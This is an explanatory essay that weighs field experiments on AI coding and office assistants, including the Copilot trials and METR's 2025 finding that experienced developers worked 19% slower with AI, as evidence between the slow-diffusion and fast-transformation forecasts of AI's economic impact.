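# Field experiments on AI productivity as tests between fast-transformation and slow-diffusion views

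## The two views and what would count as evidence between them

Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, programs that write text and computer code on request have spread through offices, and researchers have run experiments to measure how much they help. Many are field experiments, in which participants do their real work and researchers randomly assign access to AI. The usual question is practical, such as whether AI helps programmers finish sooner or customer-service agents resolve more complaints. But the results also bear on a larger disagreement about how quickly AI will change the economy.

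Forecasters who hold the fast-transformation view expect AI to automate most skilled work within years, including the research that produces better AI, and expect large economic effects soon after. Researchers who hold the slow-diffusion view compare AI to electricity. They think it will matter a great deal, but that its large economic effects will take decades because products, organisations and rules change slowly. Diffusion here means the spread of a technology into regular use, including the changes in work that make it profitable. The founding texts of the two views appeared less than two weeks apart in April 2025.

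### The slow-diffusion view

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor set out the slow-diffusion view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, even though both transformed the economies that adopted them. They reject the idea that improvements in AI capabilities quickly increase economic output.

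They place several stages between those two gains. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models (systems trained on vast amounts of text) behind today's chatbots. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process by which use grows, and for a disruptive technology it may require new laws, new norms and changes in how firms are organised. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, pairs each stage with a way to measure it and the obstacles that slow it.

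| Stage | Example | How researchers measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Uplift studies | Capable systems are often unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals who build simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms must change |

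Uplift is the factor by which AI raises what a person gets done, measured in time or value. A field experiment on productivity is an uplift study, so it belongs in the second row, and even an excellent result leaves two stages remaining.

One obstacle is that a tool can perform worse in use than in testing. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which no one can know early enough for a prediction to be useful. Safety is another obstacle. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how much engineers could increase the amount of driving from one round to the next. Much of what an organisation knows also exists only in the heads of its staff, so AI developers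 may have to learn each industry's work separately, and sometimes each firm's.

Electrification is the main historical case in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Drawing on the economic historian Paul A. David, Narayanan and Kapoor recount that productivity statistics showed little benefit from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners who electrified their plants saw no substantial gain in efficiency until they redesigned whole factories around the production line. This also required new ways to organise, hire and train workers, which firms had to find by trial and error.

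Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, distinguish deployment from diffusion in response to the common claim that AI spreads faster than electricity did. A company can make a new model available to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that does not mean they will use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI tends to miss the bottlenecks, the stages of work that limit total output however fast the other stages become. Earlier software has already sped up much of what software can easily speed up, so AI tends to improve stages that were not holding the work back, while regulation and other outside constraints still limit the bottlenecks.

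It follows that news about capabilities, good or bad, should not change anyone's mind about the view, and the two authors accept this. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, interest in their essay surged. They told the new readers that a weak model was no reason to agree with them, and that a breakthrough the next day would be no reason to disagree. This is consistent, but it removes a large class of evidence from the dispute, leaving evidence on use, output and pay. They do make a short-run prediction about these. When the other camp asked what 2027 would look like, they answered that it would look much like 2025.

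They concede in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones. This caveat has since become more prominent. In the original essay, they thought a gradual increase in automated AI research was more likely than sudden self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs, while arguing that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

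The economic argument has hardly changed. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan based their case on the same speed limits in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after the essay. Another post that week acknowledged that AI agents can now work on some kinds of task for very long periods with little or no help. In November Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will study bottlenecks, the pace of diffusion and the prospects of recursive self-improvement. They still expect human and organisational change to determine the pace.

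### The fast-transformation view

The other founding text, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, tells the story of a fictional company called OpenBrain from mid-2025 to the end of 2027, when the company builds AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland wrote it with three co-authors. The order of events in the story matters more than the dates for interpreting productivity experiments.

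OpenBrain aims its models at AI research before anything else. It relies on coding agents, which carry out programming tasks over many steps with little or no supervision. A coding assistant, by contrast, suggests code or answers questions while a person writes the program. Lifland explained on the Lawfare podcast that an AI able to code as well as the best human, but much faster and more cheaply, would make research significantly more productive. Better research then produces better AI, which speeds up research again.

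The scenario measures this loop with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it, counting the time that experiments take to run. OpenBrain reaches 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. In March 2027 it has 200,000 copies of a superhuman coder, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed, but the multiplier rises only to 4. People who hold this view believe in bottlenecks too, because computing power for experiments is scarce and extra coding labour brings diminishing returns. By June the multiplier is 10, but total progress speeds up only about fivefold, because better algorithms account for about half of it and the supply of computing power grows at its usual rate.

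Outside OpenBrain, much less changes for a long time. In mid-2025 agents are unreliable and expensive, and few people regularly use the general-purpose ones. In late 2026 OpenBrain releases a cheaper model, and the job market for junior software engineers falls into turmoil. The US Defense Department is a willing customer, but its bureaucracy slows its adoption of AI. In January 2027 OpenBrain withholds its best model from release, partly because the model is dangerous and partly to use it for research. Ordinary employers get a cheap AI remote worker only in July 2027, when hiring of new programmers nearly stops.

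Someone who holds this view can therefore expect small effects in ordinary firms until quite late. The strongest systems are inside the laboratories, so a study of ordinary firms measures the effects of the weaker systems those firms use. A finding from 2025 that AI changed little at an insurance company or a law firm would fit the scenario nearly as well as it fits the slow-diffusion view. But once companies sell agents that can do most remote work better and more cheaply than people, continued lack of change in the labour market would count heavily against the scenario.

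The dates in *AI 2027* are less certain than its title suggests. According to the AI Futures Project, 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to match people across the board, but its median estimates were somewhat later. It also thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than described. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the team had wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, knowing that each added detail made it less likely to come true.

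In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put measurable progress at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and later revised this to about 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027.

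### From a single task to the whole economy

The evidence comes from a chain of five settings. The first is a single task, such as fixing a bug or drafting a letter, where researchers can time people with and without AI. The second is the worker, whose week contains many tasks, some of which AI does not affect. The third is the firm, which has to turn its workers' time into products that someone buys. The fourth is the economy, where output per hour, pay and employment show what all the firms together have gained. The last is the AI laboratory, where the worker is an AI researcher and the product is better AI.

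A productivity gain at one link may not reach the next. The pass-through is the share of the gain that does. If programmers write code twice as fast but their company releases only 10% more software, most of the gain hasn't reached the company's releases, perhaps because the extra code is waiting for review.

Large gains on single tasks are compatible with both views, and so, for now, is weak pass-through in ordinary firms. For the economy as a whole, Narayanan and Kapoor expect a gradual rise over decades, while *AI 2027* predicts a long quiet period followed by an abrupt change. The two views are hard to tell apart during the quiet period.

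The two views make different early predictions about AI research, because the fast-transformation view needs it to speed up before much else does. Evidence of such a speedup would settle only half of the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement is near, but they also think that if it came, better technical design could not remove the external obstacles to building and using powerful AI. The fast-transformation view requires both that AI will greatly speed up AI research and that the resulting systems will get past the obstacles that slowed every earlier technology. Evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the second. People from both camps have written a joint essay on what they agree about, but they still disagree on this point.

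### How the studies work

In a randomised trial, researchers let chance decide who gets the thing they want to test. The others form the control group, whose results show what would have happened without it. Suppose a company flips a coin to decide which of its 200 programmers get an AI tool. Those with the tool take eight hours on average to finish a job, and those without it take ten, so the tool has cut the time by 20%. The uplift in time is ten divided by eight, or 1.25. Readers often confuse the two figures, and the difference between them grows with the size of the effect. A cut of 50%, for example, is an uplift of 2.

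Random assignment matters because of selection effects, which are distortions that arise when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. If programmers chose whether to use the AI tool, the keenest might take it, and they may be faster with or without it. Random assignment spreads them across both groups. It doesn't correct for people who refused to join the trial, so even a perfectly run trial may describe an unusual set of workers. Some researchers randomise tasks instead of people, so that they can compare each programmer's work with AI to the same programmer's work without it.

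With 200 people, chance still affects any average, and a confidence interval indicates how large that effect might be. Researchers calculate a 95% interval by a method that would capture the tool's true effect in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the experiment. If the interval around the 20% cut ran from 2% to 38%, the trial would be good evidence that the tool helps but would leave the size of the benefit very uncertain. The interval accounts only for chance, not for unusual volunteers or a tool that was a year out of date.

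Few employers, and no countries, let researchers randomly assign AI to whole firms or industries. To estimate effects at that scale, economists often use difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. Suppose output per worker rises from 100 to 112 at firms that adopt AI, and from 90 to 97 at firms that do not. The adopters gained 12 and the others gained 7 without AI, so economists using this method attribute the remaining 5 to AI. This assumes that the adopters would also have gained 7 if they had never adopted AI. Firms that adopt AI early are often growing faster already, and in that case the estimate includes growth that would have happened anyway.

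### How far a result should move opinion

A well-run study can tell us what AI did to a group of workers and still tell us almost nothing about which view is right. For that we need to know how strongly each view led us to expect the result. Probability theory gives a simple rule:

odds after the result = odds before the result × (probability of the result if one view is right ÷ probability of the result if the other is right)

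The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a 2025 trial finds that office workers save a modest amount of time with a chatbot, and that this result had a probability of 95% under the slow-diffusion view and 80% under the fast-transformation view. The ratio is 95 to 80, or about 1.19, so a reader who began with even odds should move only slightly, to 54:46 in favour of slow diffusion. Now suppose that national output per hour grows at several times its usual rate for two years running, and that this had a probability of 60% under the fast-transformation view and 10% under the slow-diffusion view. The odds go from even to 6:1 in favour of fast transformation.

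A result of the second kind is diagnostic, meaning that the first view made it clearly more probable than the other did. It would take ten or eleven weak results, all independent and pointing the same way, to move the odds as far, and trials of similar tools on similar workers are not independent of one another.

Evidence can be consistent with one view without favouring it much over the other. In the May 2026 newsletter, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about the labour market. Thompson notes that economic growth has been average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages are rising even in some occupations that looked vulnerable to AI. He concludes that this is what one would expect so far from a normal technology. He is right, but the scenario in *AI 2027* also has no large shock to employment until the second half of 2027, so an ordinary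 labour market in the spring of 2026 shifts the odds between the two views only slightly.

The rule also means that when both views strongly predict a result, finding it is weak evidence but failing to find it is much stronger evidence. Trials expected to produce such a result are therefore still worth running. In the first example, the chance of *not* finding a modest gain was 5% on the slow-diffusion view and 20% on the fast-transformation view, so a quite different result, such as a huge gain, would have moved the odds 4:1 towards fast transformation.

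This is hard to apply because neither camp has said how probable it considers most of the results in question. Narayanan and Kapoor say they have not tried to quantify probabilities. The AI Futures Project attaches probabilities to dates, which is more than most forecasters do, but seldom to the outcome of a trial in an ordinary workplace. Readers therefore have to choose the probabilities themselves, and it is easy to do so after seeing the results. When the Knight First Amendment Institute essay described the benefits found in uplift studies as "typically modest", it was summarising trials that had already reported their results. Those trials helped to shape the view, so they cannot also serve as a fresh test of it.

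### Side assumptions

To predict the result of a particular trial from a general view about AI, people also need assumptions about which model the participants used, which workers took part, and how long after the tool's launch the researchers took their measurements. If the result contradicts the prediction, they can always give up one of these assumptions and keep the view.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) estimates when an automated coder will arrive. It takes the present uplift in time for software engineers at leading AI companies, subtracts one, and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's own inputs are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. The best-known experimental evidence, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had put the uplift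 much lower, at between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought these figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Kokotajlo therefore treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound.

This correction is legitimate, and METR had suggested it before anyone needed it for a forecast, but its size is less well supported. To get from 1.2 to 2, Kokotajlo relies on other sources, including one researcher's private estimate of 1.7 and a survey in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up at 4. Kokotajlo and the co-authors think those employees probably overestimate. Trials are meant to replace self-reports, so Kokotajlo is in effect using a weaker kind of evidence to correct the trial.

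The starting uplift affects the forecast less than the doubling time does. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the uplift reaches 20 in about 21 months, in the spring of 2028. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to the spring of 2029, and starting from 1.04, the lowest figure, moves it to the spring of 2030. A forecaster could therefore accept METR's most discouraging number and still expect an automated coder within four years. With a doubling time of ten months instead of five, the lowest starting point leads to early 2034. A single trial can't establish the trend that a forecast like this depends on, because it measures uplift only at one level. That requires repeated and comparable trials. A comment beneath the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, written from the authors' side, cited a solid trend in coding uplift as the kind of evidence that could change their forecasts.

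Proponents of the fast-transformation view can also discount any disappointing trial by saying that AI models have improved since it was run. Trials take time to run and publish, so this will often be true. If uplift grows as Kokotajlo assumes, a figure of 1.1 measured in a trial would have risen to about 1.5 by the time the paper came out a year later. But the objection has no value as evidence unless someone repeats the trial with newer models.

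The slow-diffusion view is compatible with just as many results, mostly because it allows for long delays. Electricity took nearly 40 years, so three or even ten flat years of productivity data would be consistent with it. If a trial found that AI tripled the speed of programmers, Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this is a gain at the product stage, and that adoption and adaptation are still to come. If software companies then doubled their output, they could reply that software is lightly regulated and that its mistakes usually do little harm, unlike those in medicine or driving. Each reply would be reasonable, but someone who made all of them in turn, each time after seeing the data, would no longer be testing the view.

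A side assumption is fair, rather than an excuse, mostly if it was made before the results were known and is applied to welcome results too. Someone who discounts a small uplift because keen users stayed out of the trial should also discount a large one from a survey that attracted keen users. A prediction that specifies the model, the workers, the size of the effect and the date leaves little to adjust afterwards. For example, a trial could refute the claim that "programmers at mid-sized firms who use this year's coding agents will ship 30% more working features within twelve months", whereas "AI will raise productivity" is too vague for any trial to refute.

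## The first trials of AI help for programmers and office workers

The trials that set expectations about AI at work ran between 2022 and 2024 and used tools that employers have since replaced. Most tested coding assistants that suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. The best-known result, that programmers finish 56% faster with AI, is still central to the debate. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review from August, every later study of a broader group of programmers found a smaller effect.

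### Timing a set task

The 56% figure comes from an experiment in May and June 2022, just before GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code, released its Copilot assistant to the public. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 programmers through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Each had to write a simple JavaScript web server, which receives a request for a file and returns the file or an error code. They were timed until their code passed twelve automatic tests, which they could see in advance. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

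The researchers randomly gave 45 of the programmers access to Copilot and left 50 without it. Those with access took 71 minutes on average and those without took 161, a reduction of 56%, with a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 89%. These averages cover only the 35 people in each group who finished. The researchers did not measure the quality of the code.

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) considered the task a poor guide to ordinary programming, pointing out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that AI models have probably seen a lot of similar code in training. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that large projects might give different results, but suggested that a gain of this size across all computing jobs would notably affect GDP growth. Within months, *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) cited the experiment as evidence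 that AI was already having a "dramatic impact" on software development.

Two years later, Paradis, Grey and colleagues at Google designed a more realistic task for *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024). They gave 96 of the company's engineers ten files containing 474 lines of unfamiliar code. The engineers had to add a service that recorded messages from a fictitious product, using Google's own systems for building and testing software. Half switched on three AI features, which completed code, adapted pasted code to its surroundings, and turned written instructions into code. The other half switched them off.

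The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, compared with 114 for the others. After adjusting for differences such as seniority and daily hours of coding, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI cut the time by 21%, but the interval around that estimate runs from a 40% reduction to a 3% increase. They think they found a smaller effect than Peng's team mainly because they studied full-time Google engineers instead of freelancers. They also expected the true effect to change as the tools improved.

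### Counting real work

Unlike the previous two experiments, the field experiments analysed in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) measured programmers doing their ordinary jobs. Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran them in 2022 and 2023 to help decide how widely to adopt Copilot. Microsoft and Accenture randomly chose who got access, while the manufacturer gave it to everyone but randomised the date. The combined analysis covers 4,867 programmers.

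These programmers were all working on different things, so the researchers counted pull requests instead of timing a common task. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review before it is added to the shared program. Programmers who used Copilot completed 26% more of them per week, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%. Of the three estimates (27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer), only Microsoft's was clearly above zero. Accenture had abandoned an earlier trial after layoffs that removed 42% of the participants. The incomplete data from that trial gave an estimated 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error almost as large, and including it lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

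The 26% is the estimated effect on people who used Copilot because their employer offered it. A company can randomise who is offered the tool but not who uses it, and 30% to 40% of the programmers never tried it. During the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, the offer raised pull requests by 3.9%, which is too small to distinguish from chance. To estimate the effect on a user, the researchers divided this by the difference in use between programmers who were offered Copilot and those who were not, which their figures imply was about 18 percentage points. This gives 22%, or 27% when weeks with a larger difference in use are given more weight. The method is sound if the offer affected output only through use of the tool, but it magnifies chance variation along with the effect.

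Pull requests also have no fixed size. Becker and colleagues object that AI can raise counts of pull requests or lines of code without making anyone more productive. If a programmer used to write a feature in 200 lines and now accepts an assistant's 300-line version that does the same thing, the line count rises by 50%. If the programmer used to submit the feature as one pull request and now submits it as three, the count of pull requests triples, but the program does nothing new. Counts can also miss real gains, for example if an assistant enables someone to fit a larger feature into a single pull request.

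Programmers at Microsoft may have put less work into each pull request. Pull requests rose by 27%, but commits, the smaller saved changes that make up a pull request, rose by only 18%. These estimates imply about 7% fewer commits per pull request, although both are too noisy to establish a drop. Cui and colleagues reply that each organisation has settled habits about how much work goes into a pull request. They also found that reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the code after programmers adopted Copilot. But at Accenture, the share of builds (attempts to turn the code into a working program) that succeeded fell by 17%.

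The problem persists with newer tools. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) estimate that Microsoft engineers who took up coding agents early this year merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. They acknowledge that this measure rewards small, frequent pull requests. The engineers also chose whether to use the agents and already had older AI tools, so the 24% does not replicate the earlier 26%.

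Timing a fixed task avoids these distortions because both groups do the same work. But the researchers choose the task, and they may pick one that suits the AI unusually well. METR combined the advantages of both designs in its 2025 trial, in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI. The developers listed real tasks from their own projects, and METR then randomly selected the ones they could use AI for.

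### Email, meetings and documents

Researchers also found gains for writers, consultants and customer-support agents, but the broadest early trial covered general office work. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's programs for email, documents and video meetings. Software logs recorded how long people spent in each program, but not what they wrote or how good it was, so the trial measured changes in working habits, not productivity.

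Workers who used the assistant in at least half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a cut of 31%, while replying to about as many conversations as before. The average saving for everyone offered access was 1.3 hours. Time in meetings did not change, even though people used the assistant in meetings more than anywhere else. Regular users finished documents they wrote with colleagues about 25% sooner, in roughly nine days instead of twelve. The assistant had no clear effect on documents they wrote alone or on the total number of documents they completed.

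Dillon and colleagues attribute the pattern to coordination. People can change how they handle their inbox on their own, but shortening a meeting requires everyone in it to agree. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report on the same experiment, raises another possibility. If AI makes meetings more useful, people may move more of their work into them, so total meeting time may stay the same. The researchers saw little change in the kinds of meetings people attended, which favours the first explanation.

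These results favour the slow-diffusion view only slightly. They look like slow diffusion on a small scale, since individual habits changed within a month and shared habits did not change in six months. Which firm people worked for also predicted how much they used the assistant better than their own earlier work patterns did. But each firm could buy no more than 300 licences at the time, and the typical participant had only one close colleague with access. A firm can hardly reorganise its meetings around a tool that most people in the room do not have, so someone who held the fast-transformation view would have expected the same result.

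### Why the results do not add up to one number

The headline figures of 56% and 21% are cuts in time, whereas the 26% is a rise in output, so they are not on the same scale. Peng and colleagues describe their result as a 55.8% increase in productivity, but a 55.8% cut in time is an uplift of 2.26. The table converts each result to an uplift. The last row assumes that people dealt with the same amount of email as before.

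| Trial | What the researchers measured | Reported effect | Uplift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Time for one set task | 56% less time | 2.26 | 1.27 to 9.1 |
| Paradis and colleagues | Time for one set task | 21% less time | 1.27 | 0.97 to 1.67 |
| Cui and colleagues | Pull requests per week | 26% more | 1.26 | 1.06 to 1.46 |
| Dillon and colleagues | Weekly hours on email, regular users | 31% less time | 1.44 | 1.30 to 1.61 |

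On this scale, the second and third results are nearly the same, and the drop from the first is much steeper than it looks in percentages. But the first trial was so imprecise that an uplift of 1.3 falls within the intervals of all three programming trials.

Studies can measure different things even when their results are converted to the same units. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, such as satisfaction or code quality. A typical paper used about five. Even the time to complete a task could be recorded as minutes on a clock, a percentage people estimated afterwards, a score on an agreement scale or a remark in an interview. The reviewers judged that they could not combine the effect sizes statistically, and they could often say only whether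 a measure had improved or worsened.

The direction of the results also depends on the kind of measure. Wittig and colleagues classed 71% of the results based on people's perceptions as positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective data. In the 2022 experiment, programmers who had used Copilot estimated on average that it had raised their productivity by 35%, and the control group, who had only watched a one-minute video about it, also estimated 35%.

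Two measures of an AI tool's benefit can disagree even when the same people report both. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,989 developers at the bank BNY Mellon. While 86% were satisfied with Copilot, about 60% thought it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between the two answers was 0.34, so either one accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other. Averaging such measures would produce a number that doesn't describe any particular benefit.

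### Why both views had room for these gains

Gains of 20% to 50% on single tasks are compatible with both views, since neither expected the autocomplete tools of 2022 to transform the economy or made a precise prediction about gains in this range. The fast-transformation view would have lost some credibility if none of these trials had found any benefit. A fivefold productivity gain that quickly appeared in finished products would have been a serious problem for the slow-diffusion view.

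The trials also do not reliably measure the rate of improvement. Between 2022 and 2024, the measured uplift on set programming tasks fell from 2.26 to 1.27 even though the models got better. The researchers had changed the task, the tool and the workers at the same time, so the fall does not show a trend.

The two views differ more over how to interpret the gap between results on a set task and results over a working week. Cui and colleagues suggest that Copilot may help less with some real code, and that coding is only part of a programmer's job. The second reason could explain the gap by itself. If Copilot made programmers 2.26 times as fast at tasks that take up 37% of their working time and didn't help with the rest, their total output would rise by 26%. Even a tool that did those tasks instantly would raise output by only 59%.

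On the slow-diffusion view, the other 63%, which includes reviewing code, meeting colleagues and deciding what to build, is a bottleneck. On the fast-transformation view, AI will take over this work next, and the bottleneck disappears once agents can do it. An experiment with an autocomplete tool cannot show which view is right, because the programmer still has to do all of this work.

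## The 2025 trial in which experienced developers worked more slowly

METR ran its trial of experienced developers from February to June 2025. Their tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) includes the trial in its work on detecting early signs that AI is accelerating AI research. The fast-transformation view depends on that acceleration as a first step.

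### From task list to coin flip

The participants were 16 programmers who contribute to large open-source projects. The projects included scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and a compiler for the programming language Haskell. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years and made 1,500 commits.

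Each developer listed real work their project needed, such as bug fixes or new features, and split larger jobs into pieces of two hours or less where possible. For each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. METR then flipped a simulated coin to decide whether the developer could use AI. In one task, a function that divides text into sentences was counting every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The developer was assigned to work without AI and finished in 24 minutes.

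On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI that can answer questions or edit files, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time. METR paid for Cursor and gave each developer basic training in a half-hour call. Nearly all of the developers had used chatbots such as ChatGPT before, but only 44% had used Cursor. On tasks without AI, they could still use ordinary search engines.

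Developers did the tasks in whatever order they preferred, recorded their screens, and submitted the finished code for the project's usual review. They reported how long they had actively worked before and after the review, leaving out any days spent waiting for a reviewer. METR paid them $150 an hour. It decided against a bonus for each completed task because that might have led developers to split up tasks or lower their standards. The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took two hours on average.

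### Estimating the effect

Becker and colleagues define the effect of AI as

S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI disallowed] − 1

where E stands for the expected, or average, time. If AI halved the time, S would be −0.5, and if AI doubled it, S would be 1.

The simplest estimate of S compares the two averages directly, and it shows tasks taking 34% longer with AI. But the coin had happened to assign slightly harder tasks to AI. Before the flip, developers had forecast that these tasks would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. A gap of this size can easily arise by chance, but it makes AI look worse than it was. Becker and colleagues therefore used a log-linear regression, which adjusts for difficulty:

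log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, and F is the developer's forecast of how long it would take without AI. The variable AI equals 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. The regression fits α, β and δ to all 246 tasks, and ε is the part of each task's time it doesn't explain. Because the equation uses logarithms, β measures a proportional change, so a 20-minute task and a four-hour task count equally. The slowdown is S = e^β − 1, so the measured 19% corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

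In an invented example, a developer expects one task to take 120 minutes without AI and another to take 60. The first takes 144 minutes with AI, and the second takes 60 without it. The first therefore took 2.4 times as long, but it was also forecast to take twice as long. Dividing 2.4 by 2 gives 1.2, which is a better guide to the effect of AI. The same rough correction to the trial's averages divides the raw ratio of 1.34 by the ratio of the forecasts, 116/106, and gives about 1.22, close to the 1.19 from the regression.

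For this to work, the forecasts had to track difficulty but did not have to be accurate. Their correlation with the actual times was about 0.6. Developers made them before the coin flip, so its outcome could not have influenced the forecasts. Converting β to S also assumes that AI does not change how widely times scatter around the prediction. If AI made times more erratic as well as longer, the formula would understate the increase in the average.

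METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the increase in task time. Expressed as an uplift in time, the result is 0.84, with an interval from 0.72 to 0.98. This interval is entirely below the one from the three company trials of Copilot and barely overlaps the one from Google's trial.

The estimate changed little under several checks. Four other statistical methods gave similar results. When the researchers left out 25 early tasks that they had randomised differently, the slowdown was 20%. Another 27 tasks had not gone through review by the end of the trial, so the researchers had to estimate how long the developers would have spent on changes after review. Extreme assumptions about that time still produced slowdowns of 14% and 23%.

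The slowdown could still be due to chance in how tasks were randomly assigned. Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, relays Akhil Rao's objection that a result whose error bar comes so close to zero must be fragile, and agrees that this is a good rule of thumb. Becker and colleagues also tried a method that allows for chance both in which developers took part and in which tasks they did. It gave a somewhat wider interval, and an interval that starts at 2% needs to widen only slightly to include zero. The trial is good evidence against a large speedup for these developers, but weaker evidence that AI slowed them down at all.

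### Where the time went

To find out what the developers were doing, METR had people with programming experience label 143 hours of screen recordings, about 29% of all the time worked. They sorted the footage into 27 activities, with a resolution of about ten seconds. The researchers then discarded recordings that were broken, showed cheating or differed from the reported time by more than 20%, which left 84 hours from 74 tasks.

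When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for or reading information, and instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the output. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that would be roughly 11 minutes and 5 minutes. The developers were also idle, with nothing happening on the screen, for a somewhat larger share of their time. The researchers labelled the shorter screen recordings first, so these shares may not hold for longer tasks.

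Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. When they rejected one, they either tried another prompt or gave up and reversed the changes. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding all the changes and doing the work by hand. Of the developers, 75% reported reading every line of the code they accepted, and 56% often had to make major changes to it.

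Most developers used AI when it was allowed. In the usable recordings of those tasks, they worked without a chatbot or agent in only 16% of cases, and they had AI autocomplete switched on for the vast majority of tasks. Because they were free to work without AI whenever it seemed slower, the slowdown suggests that they either misjudged how much it helped or valued it for something other than speed.

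### Forecasts and impressions

While the trial was running, METR asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. It told them about the trial's design, the projects and the developers' experience with AI tools, and offered most of the experts up to $50 for an accurate forecast. The table compares their average predictions with the developers' own predictions and the measured result.

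| Source | Change in time with AI | Uplift in time |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning experts, forecast | 38% shorter | 1.61 |
| Economists, forecast | 39% shorter | 1.64 |
| Developers, forecast before each task | 24% shorter | 1.32 |
| Developers, estimate after the trial | 20% shorter | 1.25 |
| Measured result | 19% longer | 0.84 |

None of the machine-learning experts predicted a slowdown. Their forecasts ranged from no change to an 89% cut in time. The economists were just as optimistic on average, although one predicted that tasks would take 82% longer. METR had told the experts that 25% of the developers had used Cursor before, but the true figure was 44%. The correct figure would have given them reason to expect more from the tools.

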